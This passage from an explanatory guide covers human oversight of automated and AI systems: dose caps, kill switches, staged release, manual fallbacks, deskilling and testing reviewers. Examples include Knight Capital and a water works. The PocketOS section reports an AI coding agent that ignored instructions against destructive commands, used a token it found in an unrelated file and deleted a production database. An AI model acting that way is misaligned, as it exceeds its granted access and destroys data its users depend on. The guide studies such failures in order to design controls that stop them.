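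| Authority to stop | None until someone uses it, then the time it takes to restart | After one reprimand for a false alarm, staff phone a manager first |

### Capping the chlorine dose

The managers first consider letting the AI system change the dose by at most 10% at a time. Suppose that twice the usual dose is dangerous. The cap prevents the system from reaching it in one step, but successive changes compound. After *n* increases, the dose is 1.1ⁿ times the usual one:

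1.1⁷ = 1.95

1.1⁸ = 2.14

The dose has therefore more than doubled by the eighth change, 1 hour 45 minutes after the first. A sensor stuck at a low reading could cause this without breaking the rule, because each change looks acceptable by itself. Repeated decreases would bring the dose below half its starting level by the seventh change, an hour and a half after the first.

Instead, the managers could keep the dose within 20% of the last one a person confirmed. The dose then can't double until someone confirms a higher one, however many changes the AI system makes.

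| Time since the first change | Highest dose with a cap of 10% per change | Highest dose with a cap of 20% from the confirmed dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (first change) | 110% | 120% |
| 45 minutes (fourth) | 146% | 120% |
| 1 hour 45 minutes (eighth) | 214% | 120% |
| 3 hours 45 minutes (sixteenth) | 459%, if the pump can deliver it | 120% |

The operator already tests the water every hour and can confirm the dose then, so this adds little work. But it can cause an underdose. If a storm muddies the river and the water suddenly needs 50% more chlorine, the system raises the dose by 20% and alerts the operator. If the operator takes 20 minutes to test the water and enter the right dose, 200 cubic metres get too little chlorine. The 10% rule would be slower here, since the system would need five changes and a full hour to reach the right dose.

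How well the 20% cap works also depends on what counts as confirmation. If an operator confirms whatever is on the screen, the limit moves each time. After three careless confirmations, the dose can reach 1.2⁴ (about 2.07) times the original, which could take three hours if confirmations are hourly. The operator should therefore have to enter the reading from the separate meter, and the works needs a fixed maximum that no confirmation can raise. Both limits belong in a device that the AI system's account can't change, because an intruder using that account could otherwise change them first.

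For the pumps, limiting how fast their speed can change would work better than having a person approve changes. If the motor controller makes every speed change take several minutes, no command from the AI system can cause a sudden surge. An engineer who needs a faster change for a test would have to get someone's approval to lift the limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had position limits too, but they didn't stop the system that failed on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

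Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for retail orders, so Knight wrote new code for the router. This code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. On any server that still had the old code, the flag would start Power Peg, which would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

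From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check. Installing in stages probably gave little protection, because the servers had no orders for the programme to process until it opened on 1 August.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight still had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

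After the market opened, the eighth server turned part of a batch of 212 customer orders into a huge number of trades. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

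The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left Power Peg in place there too. Those servers then began to do the same as the eighth. After 45 minutes, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion in shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion in others. It lost over $460 million.

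The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a connected limit would have tripped in under a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted legitimate trading, but even a $100 million limit would have tripped in about 40 seconds.

Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies. It also had a warning the previous October, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check of the installation could have prevented the events of 1 August.

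### How much a faster stop would have saved

Srivastava and Sah use their expected-loss formula to estimate what better oversight would have saved Knight. They put the loss at $440 million and the most Knight could have lost at $500 million. They also use Knight's automation level, which they rate at 0.9, as the probability that a failure does harm. They then solve for the probability of failure:

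$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

P(F) ≈ 0.98

They interpret this as near-certain failure for each deployment, but that doesn't follow, because the formula gives an average loss over many deployments and $440 million was the loss from one. If one deployment in 1,000 failed this way, the expected loss per deployment would be $450,000, and a loss of $440 million could still happen. Using the SEC's higher loss figure of $460 million would make the probability of failure 1.02, which is impossible.

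For their counterfactual, Srivastava and Sah imagine a kill switch that halts trading within five minutes and a person who must approve abnormal orders. They assume that this cuts the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15:

0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million ≈ $74 million

That is 83% less than $440 million. But the failure probability and the maximum loss appear in both figures and cancel, which leaves the assumption they started with:

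1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.9 = 83%

If the paper had assumed 0.45 instead, the reduction would have been 50%. Its only support for 0.15 is that the value goes in the expected direction. The paper calls the case illustrative but later says it "reveals" that losses could have fallen by over 80%. The other scenario, better testing before release, cuts the loss by 90%, but it also starts from the unsupported figure of 0.98.

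Halting trading after five minutes would mainly have reduced the loss, since the first bad trades would already have gone through. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so it would have lost about $51 million in five minutes, or 89% less than it actually did. This estimate is also rough, because the loss didn't necessarily grow at a constant rate. It suggests that stopping early would have saved most of the money, but nobody can calculate a reliable percentage from the order.

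### Permission to stop first

The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to diagnose the fault first.

Suppose halting trading for a false alarm costs $5 million. Ten minutes spent diagnosing a real fault before halting would have cost Knight about $100 million at its average rate of loss. Stopping first is then cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%, so someone who has to prove the fault before stopping the system will usually stop it too late.

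Staff also need to know which action is safe. Knight's staff made things worse by changing the software while it was still trading. Disconnecting the router would have stopped new orders whatever the cause. At the water works, an operator can safely keep the outlet closed for hours, but switching off the dosing pump while the outlet is open would send untreated water towards the town.

Restarting needs more caution than stopping. The water works could let any operator close the outlet alone but require two people to agree to reopen it. Where harm builds up in seconds, as it did at Knight, the stop has to be automatic, and a person should decide when to restart.

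### Staged release and a second pair of eyes

Staged release protects only if each stage puts the new version to real use and someone examines the result before the next stage. For the ten towns that use the same AI system to dose their water, the supplier could send each new version to one town for a week, then to three more for a week, and then to the remaining six. If a fault appears in the first week, the other nine towns can still lend water tankers to the affected one.

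The last six towns wait two weeks for every improvement. When the new version fixes a security hole, they stay exposed during that time, so the supplier needs a faster route for urgent fixes. That route will gradually become the normal one unless someone reviews each use of it. Staging can also miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. For example, a version that miscalculates spring floodwater would pass every stage in July.

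A second person could have caught Knight's error in a few minutes by listing the software on all eight servers. A second check works best when the person does it from scratch. If two technicians each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. If the second technician only reads and signs the first one's checklist, the pair will still miss about one in ten.

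### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, several outlets reported that Amazon had changed who must approve software changes made with AI tools. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents on the company's retail website in a single week, including one that locked shoppers out of the checkout and other functions for six hours. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes.

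Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, so the reported rule remains unconfirmed. The evidence is better for a less specific change. According to Roytburg, CNBC obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of its retail business. That could mean approvals, extra tests or just slower releases. The Financial Times also reported that a draft document for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference was removed before the meeting.

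Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It wrote in a blog post that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. Calling the retail incident unrelated to AI seems a stretch if the bad advice came from an AI agent. Amazon made a similar defense in February, when it blamed misconfigured access controls for an interruption to a cloud service, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

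If Amazon is right that no AI-written code was involved, a sign-off rule for such code might not have covered the incident. An engineer who wanted to avoid the wait could also easily evade the rule by not mentioning that an AI tool helped. Approvals would also take a lot of time. A senior engineer who received 40 changes a day and spent ten minutes on each would need 6 hours 40 minutes.

A rule based on what a change can affect is easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether the change can affect the checkout. Limiting how many customers a change reaches on its first day would also help, whichever account is correct.

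### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

An AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The deletion erased the production database in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. The newest backup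 Crane could find was three months old, and he spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard held every volume deletion for 48 hours so a customer could undo it, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. The agent used the API, so its deletion was not held. Railway later recovered the data, and API deletions now wait 48 hours too.

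Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume and that they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway's account of what survived is probably more reliable because Crane was writing before the recovery, although Railway has a reputation to protect. Crane also claimed that every token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its job required.

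The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Such an instruction isn't a hold point, because the command still runs if the agent ignores it. Crane concludes that the API and the token system have to enforce the rule. He suggests that customers confirm a deletion by typing the volume's name, or by text message or email. But an agent can type a name and may have access to email, so the confirmation should go through a channel it can't reach.

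A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for months. So it also needs a backup in separate custody, where no one who can delete the data can also delete the backup. At the water works, the chief engineer could hold the only password to the backup of the dose records. The managers can check the arrangement by asking whether one stolen password would be enough to destroy both the records and the backup.

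### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, a week after the PocketOS deletion, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

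They too recommend least privilege and advise issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. The system should check permission at every request, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges. One of their fictional scenarios shows why a single check isn't enough. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken those actions.

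The agencies want a person to approve any action where an error could have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until someone reviews them, which also protects evidence of an attack.

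ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. But the agents' approvals aren't independent checks if the agents share a model or a data source.

They also recommend gradual deployment. An organisation starts with little access and autonomy, evaluates the agent continuously, and then expands its access or takes it away again. They don't say how long each stage should last or what result justifies the next one, and for rare errors that is difficult to decide. At the water works, the AI system makes about 2,880 changes in a 30-day trial. If one change in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the chance of a month without any is:

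(1 − 1/10,000)²⁸⁸⁰ ≈ 75%

A clean month is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe enough for a wider limit. Over a year, the chance of seeing no dangerous change falls to about 3%, so a clean year would be much stronger evidence. But the supplier will probably release a new version before the year is over, and the managers would then have to restart the count.

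## Keep the ability to work without the system

When an operator closes the water works' outlet after a bad test, this keeps the bad water out of the town but also cuts off the rest of its supply. Someone then has to restore a safe supply, perhaps without the AI system for days or weeks. A manual fallback prepares people for that work.

### Six steps for a fallback plan

In the December 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners ask operators to plan how they would bypass or replace an AI system, and to add this to their existing safety and incident procedures. They want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or to manual work. They don't describe the plan itself, but at the water works it could have six steps:

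1. **Define the minimum service.** A crew working by hand can't adjust the dose every 15 minutes. It can set one steady dose, test the water every hour and correct the dose when a test calls for it. The managers decide that this is good enough, and that homes and the hospital get water before the parks do.
2. **Set the condition for switching.** One bad hand test closes the outlet. If a second test ten minutes later also disagrees with the dose record, the crew disconnects the AI system. The condition also has to name what replaces it. The simple fixed-rule controller will do if only the AI system is faulty, but after a suspected break-in the crew should work entirely by hand.
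3. **Keep the necessary data and tools outside the system.** The crew needs a printed dosing table, valve diagrams, phone numbers, keys and the separate chlorine meter. Each shift also prints the last day's doses, because the crew can't look them up once the network is down.
4. **Assign staff.** Two people on duty around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, make 42 person-shifts a week. If each person works five shifts, the works needs nine trained people. A plan that names only the two best operators would fail on the second day.
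5. **Rank the work.** Testing and dosing come first, then leaks, then everything else. Billing and monthly reports can wait, and staff should hear this from a manager in advance so that nobody spends the first night on a report.
6. **Plan the return.** The managers name who may reconnect the AI system and what evidence they need. For the first few days it could run as an adviser while the crew still sets the dose. Someone also has to enter the handwritten records, or the system will start with a gap in its data.

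CISA and its partners suggest using thresholds for the switching condition, such as a level of performance below which the plant defaults to a system without AI, but they leave the numbers to the operator. The condition works best if staff can check it without the AI system, since a faulty system may still report good performance.

### When switching off does harm

Closing the outlet is safe for some hours, but many other AI systems handle work that keeps arriving after someone switches them off. The people who used to do that work may have moved to other jobs.

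In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut radiologists' readings by 44%. Suppose a screening programme for 53,000 women cut its staff to match and then had to switch the system off. Going back to double reading would require 79% more work from the remaining radiologists. Without the extra work, they could double-read mammograms for only 56% of the women, and about 23,000 would have to wait.

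A planned minimum service does better. The radiologists can manage about 61,000 readings, enough to read every mammogram once and have about 8,000 readings left for consensus meetings and doubtful cases. Single reading would miss about 23 cancers, as in the imagined attack on the risk scores. Leaving 23,000 women's mammograms unread would delay the diagnosis of about 116 cancers, at the detection rate of the trial's double-reading group. Waiting is probably fine for a week-long outage, but single reading looks much better for one lasting several months, especially if the programme has decided on it beforehand.

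Backlogs hurt people sooner where the work is urgent. Imagine an ambulance service whose AI system sorts 100 calls an hour, while the staff on duty can sort 60. Three hours after someone switches the system off, 120 callers are waiting. If the system can sort 150 calls an hour when it returns, it needs another 2.4 hours to clear the queue:

120 ÷ (150 − 100) = 2.4 hours

If the system sends one call in 100 to the wrong team, leaving it on while staff recheck the most urgent calls may do less harm than the queue that would form if it were switched off. That argument depends on the error rate staying at one in 100. Nobody can assume that after a break-in, so the service should then switch the system off even if a queue forms. It can shorten the queue by calling in more staff beforehand or by sending routine calls to another number.

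### Ukraine's power companies, December 2015

Three cyber incidents show how much people have managed to do by hand. In each, attackers disabled ordinary control or office software and no AI system failed, so the incidents test only the manual fallback. Most of the accounts come from the companies or from agencies that worked with them, and companies tend to describe their own responses favorably.

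On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with the companies' staff. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, counted at least 27 affected substations and suspected there were more (*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, 2016).

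The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers, and set backup power supplies to disconnect. They corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. Thousands of fake calls blocked at least one company's call centre.

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power after several hours. Neither account describes what the crews did on site, but someone generally has to go to the substation to close a breaker that no longer responds to remote commands. If the companies had been unable to operate manually, customers might have waited for power until the damaged devices were replaced. Two months later, all three companies were still running their networks under constraints.

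Manual work couldn't replace the control room's view of the whole network, and SANS and E-ISAC say the loss of that view delayed restoration. They advise utilities to work out how many spare devices they would need and to be able to run the grid as separate islands. CISA adds that contingency plans should assume the control system is actively working against safe operation, which rules out any plan that begins with checking the screen.

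### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, lost 500 servers and 2,700 PCs to ransomware in the early hours of 19 March 2019. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, a worker in Hungary noticed the attack after two hours, followed a scripted procedure and took the whole company's network offline. That stopped the spread but left even undamaged plants without email, orders or payroll.

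After the cyberattack on Norsk Hydro, four of its five business areas kept production close to normal with manual procedures and a lot of extra work, according to the company's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes parts to order and did much worse. Two days after the attack, it was running at half its capacity, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). After a week, three of Extruded Solutions' four units were at 70% to 80%, but the fourth, Building Systems, had almost stopped (Norsk Hydro, 2019). By 5 April, the three units were at about 90% and Building Systems was at about 75%.

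Missing information was the main reason for the difference. The extrusion plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, could still heat and press metal, but its staff didn't know what to make. They normally used software to match each order to one of the company's more than 50,000 dies. A manager had told staff to print as much as they could before the servers went down. Staff then phoned customers for their orders, used old PCs from storage to print them, and had salespeople carry the paper to the machines.

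Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, describes retired employees who volunteered to come back because they knew the old paper system. (Microsoft, which Hydro had called in to help, published the article.) A company can't count on retirees for long, since each year fewer people remember how the work was done before computers.

Some office work had no good manual substitute. To pay 5,000 employees in Brazil on time, Norsk Hydro copied the previous month's pay, which its chief information officer called about 90% accurate. Suppliers with a fax machine got paid first. Reporting, billing and invoicing were still late on 5 April, according to the company's *Update on cyber attack April 5* (2019). Three weeks after the attack, the company had only four working PCs in the US.

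Operations had largely returned to normal by the end of June, although a reporter found in September that the recovery was still incomplete. Hydro's estimates of the total cost range from NOK 650 million to about NOK 800 million. It estimated the cost of the first week alone at NOK 300–350 million, about two-fifths or more of the total. People were still improvising that week, so printed order lists and a stock of clean PCs would have been most valuable then.

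### European airports, September 2025

On Friday 19 September 2025, ransomware disabled MUSE, software that lets several airlines share check-in desks and gates. Check-in kiosks and bag-drop machines stopped working, and staff in Berlin, Brussels and London had to process passengers by hand. The attack didn't affect air traffic control. The *Form 8-K* (2025) filed by RTX, which owns the software's maker, Collins Aerospace, says that customers switched to backup or manual processes.

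In Brussels, staff wrote boarding passes by hand, then worked with pen and paper alongside laptops and iPads. According to Travel Tomorrow, airlines cancelled 25 of 234 departures on Saturday and 50 of 257 on Sunday, or 15% over the weekend. The airport asked airlines to cancel half of Monday's 276 departures because Collins Aerospace couldn't yet supply a secure version of the software. The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport* (2025) reported only 40 cancellations that day, so staff apparently handled far more flights than the airport had expected. Airlines still had to cancel about one flight in ten until the following Sunday.

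Berlin cancelled fewer flights. Berlin Brandenburg Airport's *Operations at BER calm and smooth* (2025) reported that departure delays were normal on the first Sunday. Some airlines were checking in passengers manually, but others had switched to their own check-in systems, which may explain much of the difference. By 2 October almost all flights could operate, though passengers still faced longer waits. The central system came back on 5 October, 16 days after the attack, and the airport planned to reconnect airlines gradually after security tests, according to Ghana News Agency's *Berlin airport systems fixed after cyberattack two weeks ago* (2025).

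### What the three fallbacks had in common

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Airports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | Operating the grid without remote control | Paper orders, manual production, faxed payment details | Handwritten boarding passes and manual check-in |
| Service kept | None at first for about 225,000 customers, then power for all of them | Close to normal in four business areas, half in the fifth after two days | About 85% of departures in Brussels on the first weekend, almost all in Berlin by 2 October |
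| Recovery | Several hours for power, more than two months for normal operation | About three months for most operations | About 10 days until Brussels expected normal flights, 16 days until Berlin's central system returned |
| What manual work couldn't replace | A view of the whole network, and remote control | Customer orders, invoicing and accurate payroll | The speed of kiosks and bag-drop machines |

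Manual work restored the most service in Ukraine, where one action served many people. Each substation supplied an average of about 8,000 customers, based on the reported figures, so a small crew could restore power to thousands of customers in one visit. A check-in clerk serves one passenger or family at a time, so the airport could add capacity only by adding clerks or other equipment. Chlorine dosing is like the substation because one correct setting treats the whole town's water. An AI system that handles thousands of separate claims or calls a day is like the check-in desk, so its owner should expect a manual fallback to cover only part of the work.

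In all three cases, people also worked without the normal system for much longer than the first emergency lasted, so a plan that staffed only the first 24 hours would have been too short.

An AI system could be harder to replace than these systems were. The grid crews still knew how to close a breaker, and check-in staff could still recognise a valid passport. If staff have left a judgement to an AI system for years, they may no longer be able to make it themselves.

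### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported it in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

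| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Doctors who had grown used to the marks on the screen may have searched less carefully without them.

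The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI. The centres also did more colonoscopies, 1,382 in the three months after AI was introduced compared with 795 in the three months before, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The third row of the table supports these doubts, because doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, which a loss of unaided skill wouldn't by itself explain. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill.

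The result is still a good reason for a hospital to track its doctors' detection rate without AI. If the doctors have developed a habit of waiting for the AI's marks, they might recover quickly once they know about it. If they have lost skill, they would need practice before the hospital could rely on them during an outage.

People who use AI from the start of their careers may never learn the skill in the first place. Two Anthropic researchers, Shen and Tamkin (2026), tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short task, so it is weak evidence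 about a whole career, but it suggests that a plant should have new staff do the job by hand before they learn to supervise the system.

### What pilots forget

Airlines have automated flying for decades, and researchers know more about which skills fade in aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on these tasks.

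But hand skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience, so a veteran who hasn't done the task lately may be a worse choice for the fallback crew than a junior colleague who has.

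The two results are consistent if precision fades gradually while the basic ability remains. For a fallback crew, the loss of judgement is probably more serious. After a year, an operator at the water works will remember how to turn a valve but may forget how to work out a dose from the flow, the temperature and a cloudy sample. If the supervisor reads out the correct dose during a drill, the operator practises only turning the valve.

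Operators could also practise during ordinary work, as pilots do. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Similarly, operators at the water works could set the dose themselves for one quiet shift a month, with the hourly tests to catch mistakes. On other shifts, they could write down the dose they would choose before looking at the system's, which takes a few minutes and keeps them thinking about the water.

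### The reservoir and the cost of practice

Suppose the town adds a reservoir beyond the outlet. When full, it holds 7,200 cubic metres, enough for 12 hours at the normal flow. One evening, an intruder alters the AI system's doses. An operator finds the error with a hand test and closes the outlet in time. The crew then has to restart the works by hand.

| Task | Practised crew | Unpractised crew |
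|---|---|---|
| Call in the crew and disconnect the AI system | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Work out the dose and set the pump by hand | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Flush the badly dosed water | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Test the water and agree to reopen the outlet | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 9 hours | 15 hours |

The practised crew finishes with 3 hours of water left, while the unpractised crew leaves the town without water for 3 hours. Most of the difference is in how long each crew takes to find people and work out the dose. Practice can't shorten the flushing, which depends on the pipes and the flow.

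Three dry hours are well within the managers' limit of 24, so the limit alone doesn't justify the drills. The managers have to compare costs. Suppose four people spend two eight-hour days a year on drills, at $50 an hour, and colleagues on the same pay cover their normal duties:

4 people × 16 hours × $50 × 2 = $6,400 a year

If a dry hour costs the town $40,000 in closed businesses, water tankers and extra work at the hospital, the 3 hours cost $120,000. Practice then pays for itself if the works needs a long manual restart more often than about once in 19 years:

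$120,000 ÷ $6,400 = 18.75

The managers don't know how often that will happen. Most of the AI system's 3.5 dangerous changes a year are single errors, after which the crew can flush the water and carry on. Intrusions and lasting faults are rarer. If one happens every ten years, practice saves an average of $12,000 a year and costs $6,400. If one happens every 40 years, practice saves only $3,000 a year, and the managers would need another reason to pay for it, such as the danger of a fire while the hydrants are dry.

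The result also depends on how full the reservoir is when the outlet closes:

| Supply in the reservoir | Dry hours, practised crew | Dry hours, unpractised crew | Dry hours saved by practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, with a larger reservoir | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 hours, full | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 hours, half full | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Practice is worth twice as much on a hot evening when the reservoir is half empty. A larger reservoir would protect the town even if the crew had forgotten everything, but it would probably cost far more than the drills. If the town used 20% less water from the first hour, the full reservoir would last 15 hours and even the unpractised crew would finish just in time. The managers shouldn't rely on that, because people who hear that the water may run out tend to fill their bathtubs. The 9 hours are also only an assumption until someone times the crew in a drill.

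## Test the human safeguards and judge their worth

The managers of the water works have only assumed the restart time. They also assume that operators test the water every hour, recognise a bad result and close the outlet within 30 minutes. They can check these assumptions by staging a failure and timing what people do. The exercise should use the real equipment and procedures, because even a skilled operator will fail if the outlet valve has rusted open or the phone list is out of date.

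### Four ways to stage a failure

| Test | How the water works could run it | What to measure | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a known error | A supervisor swaps the hourly sample for one with far too much or too little chlorine | Errors caught, false alarms, time to notice | The operator writes down a normal reading |
| Withhold the AI system | A manager switches it off for a shift without warning | Time until staff set a dose themselves, and how good that dose is | Staff wait for the system to come back |
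| Order a stop | The shift leader tells an operator to disconnect the system while it is changing the dose | Time to stop, and any command that arrives afterwards | The pump changes speed after the stop |
| Run the fallback | Whoever is on duty that day restarts the works by hand while the reservoir is full | Hours until safe water flows, and service kept meanwhile | The restart takes longer than the reservoir lasts |

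None of these tests has to endanger the town. The swapped sample never enters the pipes, and the fixed-rule controller can stand by while the AI system is off. One person who knows about the exercise should watch it and be able to stop it. Someone also has to clear up afterwards, because leftover test data can cause real losses, as it did at Knight Capital.

The number of errors caught means little without the number of false alarms. An operator who closed the outlet after every test would catch every inserted error but also cut off the town's water. The supervisor should therefore swap in some normal samples too, and count how often the operator rejects them. A stop can also be too broad. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary, so it is worth recording how much service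 continued.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models. Anthropic couldn't separate US users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British customers lost them without warning, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that such a withdrawal could disrupt workflows overnight. A firm that turns off its AI system for a day as a drill may discover that a tool nobody had listed as critical has become critical.

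The result of a fallback drill depends heavily on which shift runs it. If the managers announce the drill for a Tuesday morning and pick the crew, they learn how well the works performs at its best. The SANS Institute suggests that organisations ask how long they would need to replace every password and access key, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". The managers of the water works could likewise ask when the night shift last closed the outlet without a manager in the building.

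### What the override rate leaves out

Many organisations already record how often reviewers reject an AI system's output. A low rate could mean that the system is good, or that the reviewers are passive, perhaps because of automation bias. Each row below describes 1,000 outputs with an override rate of 1%:

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted |
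|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, passive reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Perfect system, mistaken reviewers | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The override rate mixes three unknown quantities:

Override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs they reject by mistake. Inserted errors give an estimate of *c*, and correct cases inserted in the same way give an estimate of *f*. Suppose the reviewers catch half the inserted errors and reject 0.5% of the correct cases:

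0.01 = 0.5*e* + 0.005(1 − *e*)

*e* ≈ 0.0101

About 10 outputs in 1,000 are therefore wrong. The reviewers catch five of them and miss five, and the other five overrides are false alarms. This estimate works only if reviewers catch inserted errors about as often as real ones, so the inserted errors have to look like the system's own.

Pan wrote in his letter to The Business Times that no single formula shows whether a checkpoint works. He wanted evidence of where reviewers catch material problems and where they only add delay. Testing reviewers with inserted errors provides much of the evidence about what they catch, but a bank would still have to find out whether the errors its reviewers catch are the expensive ones.

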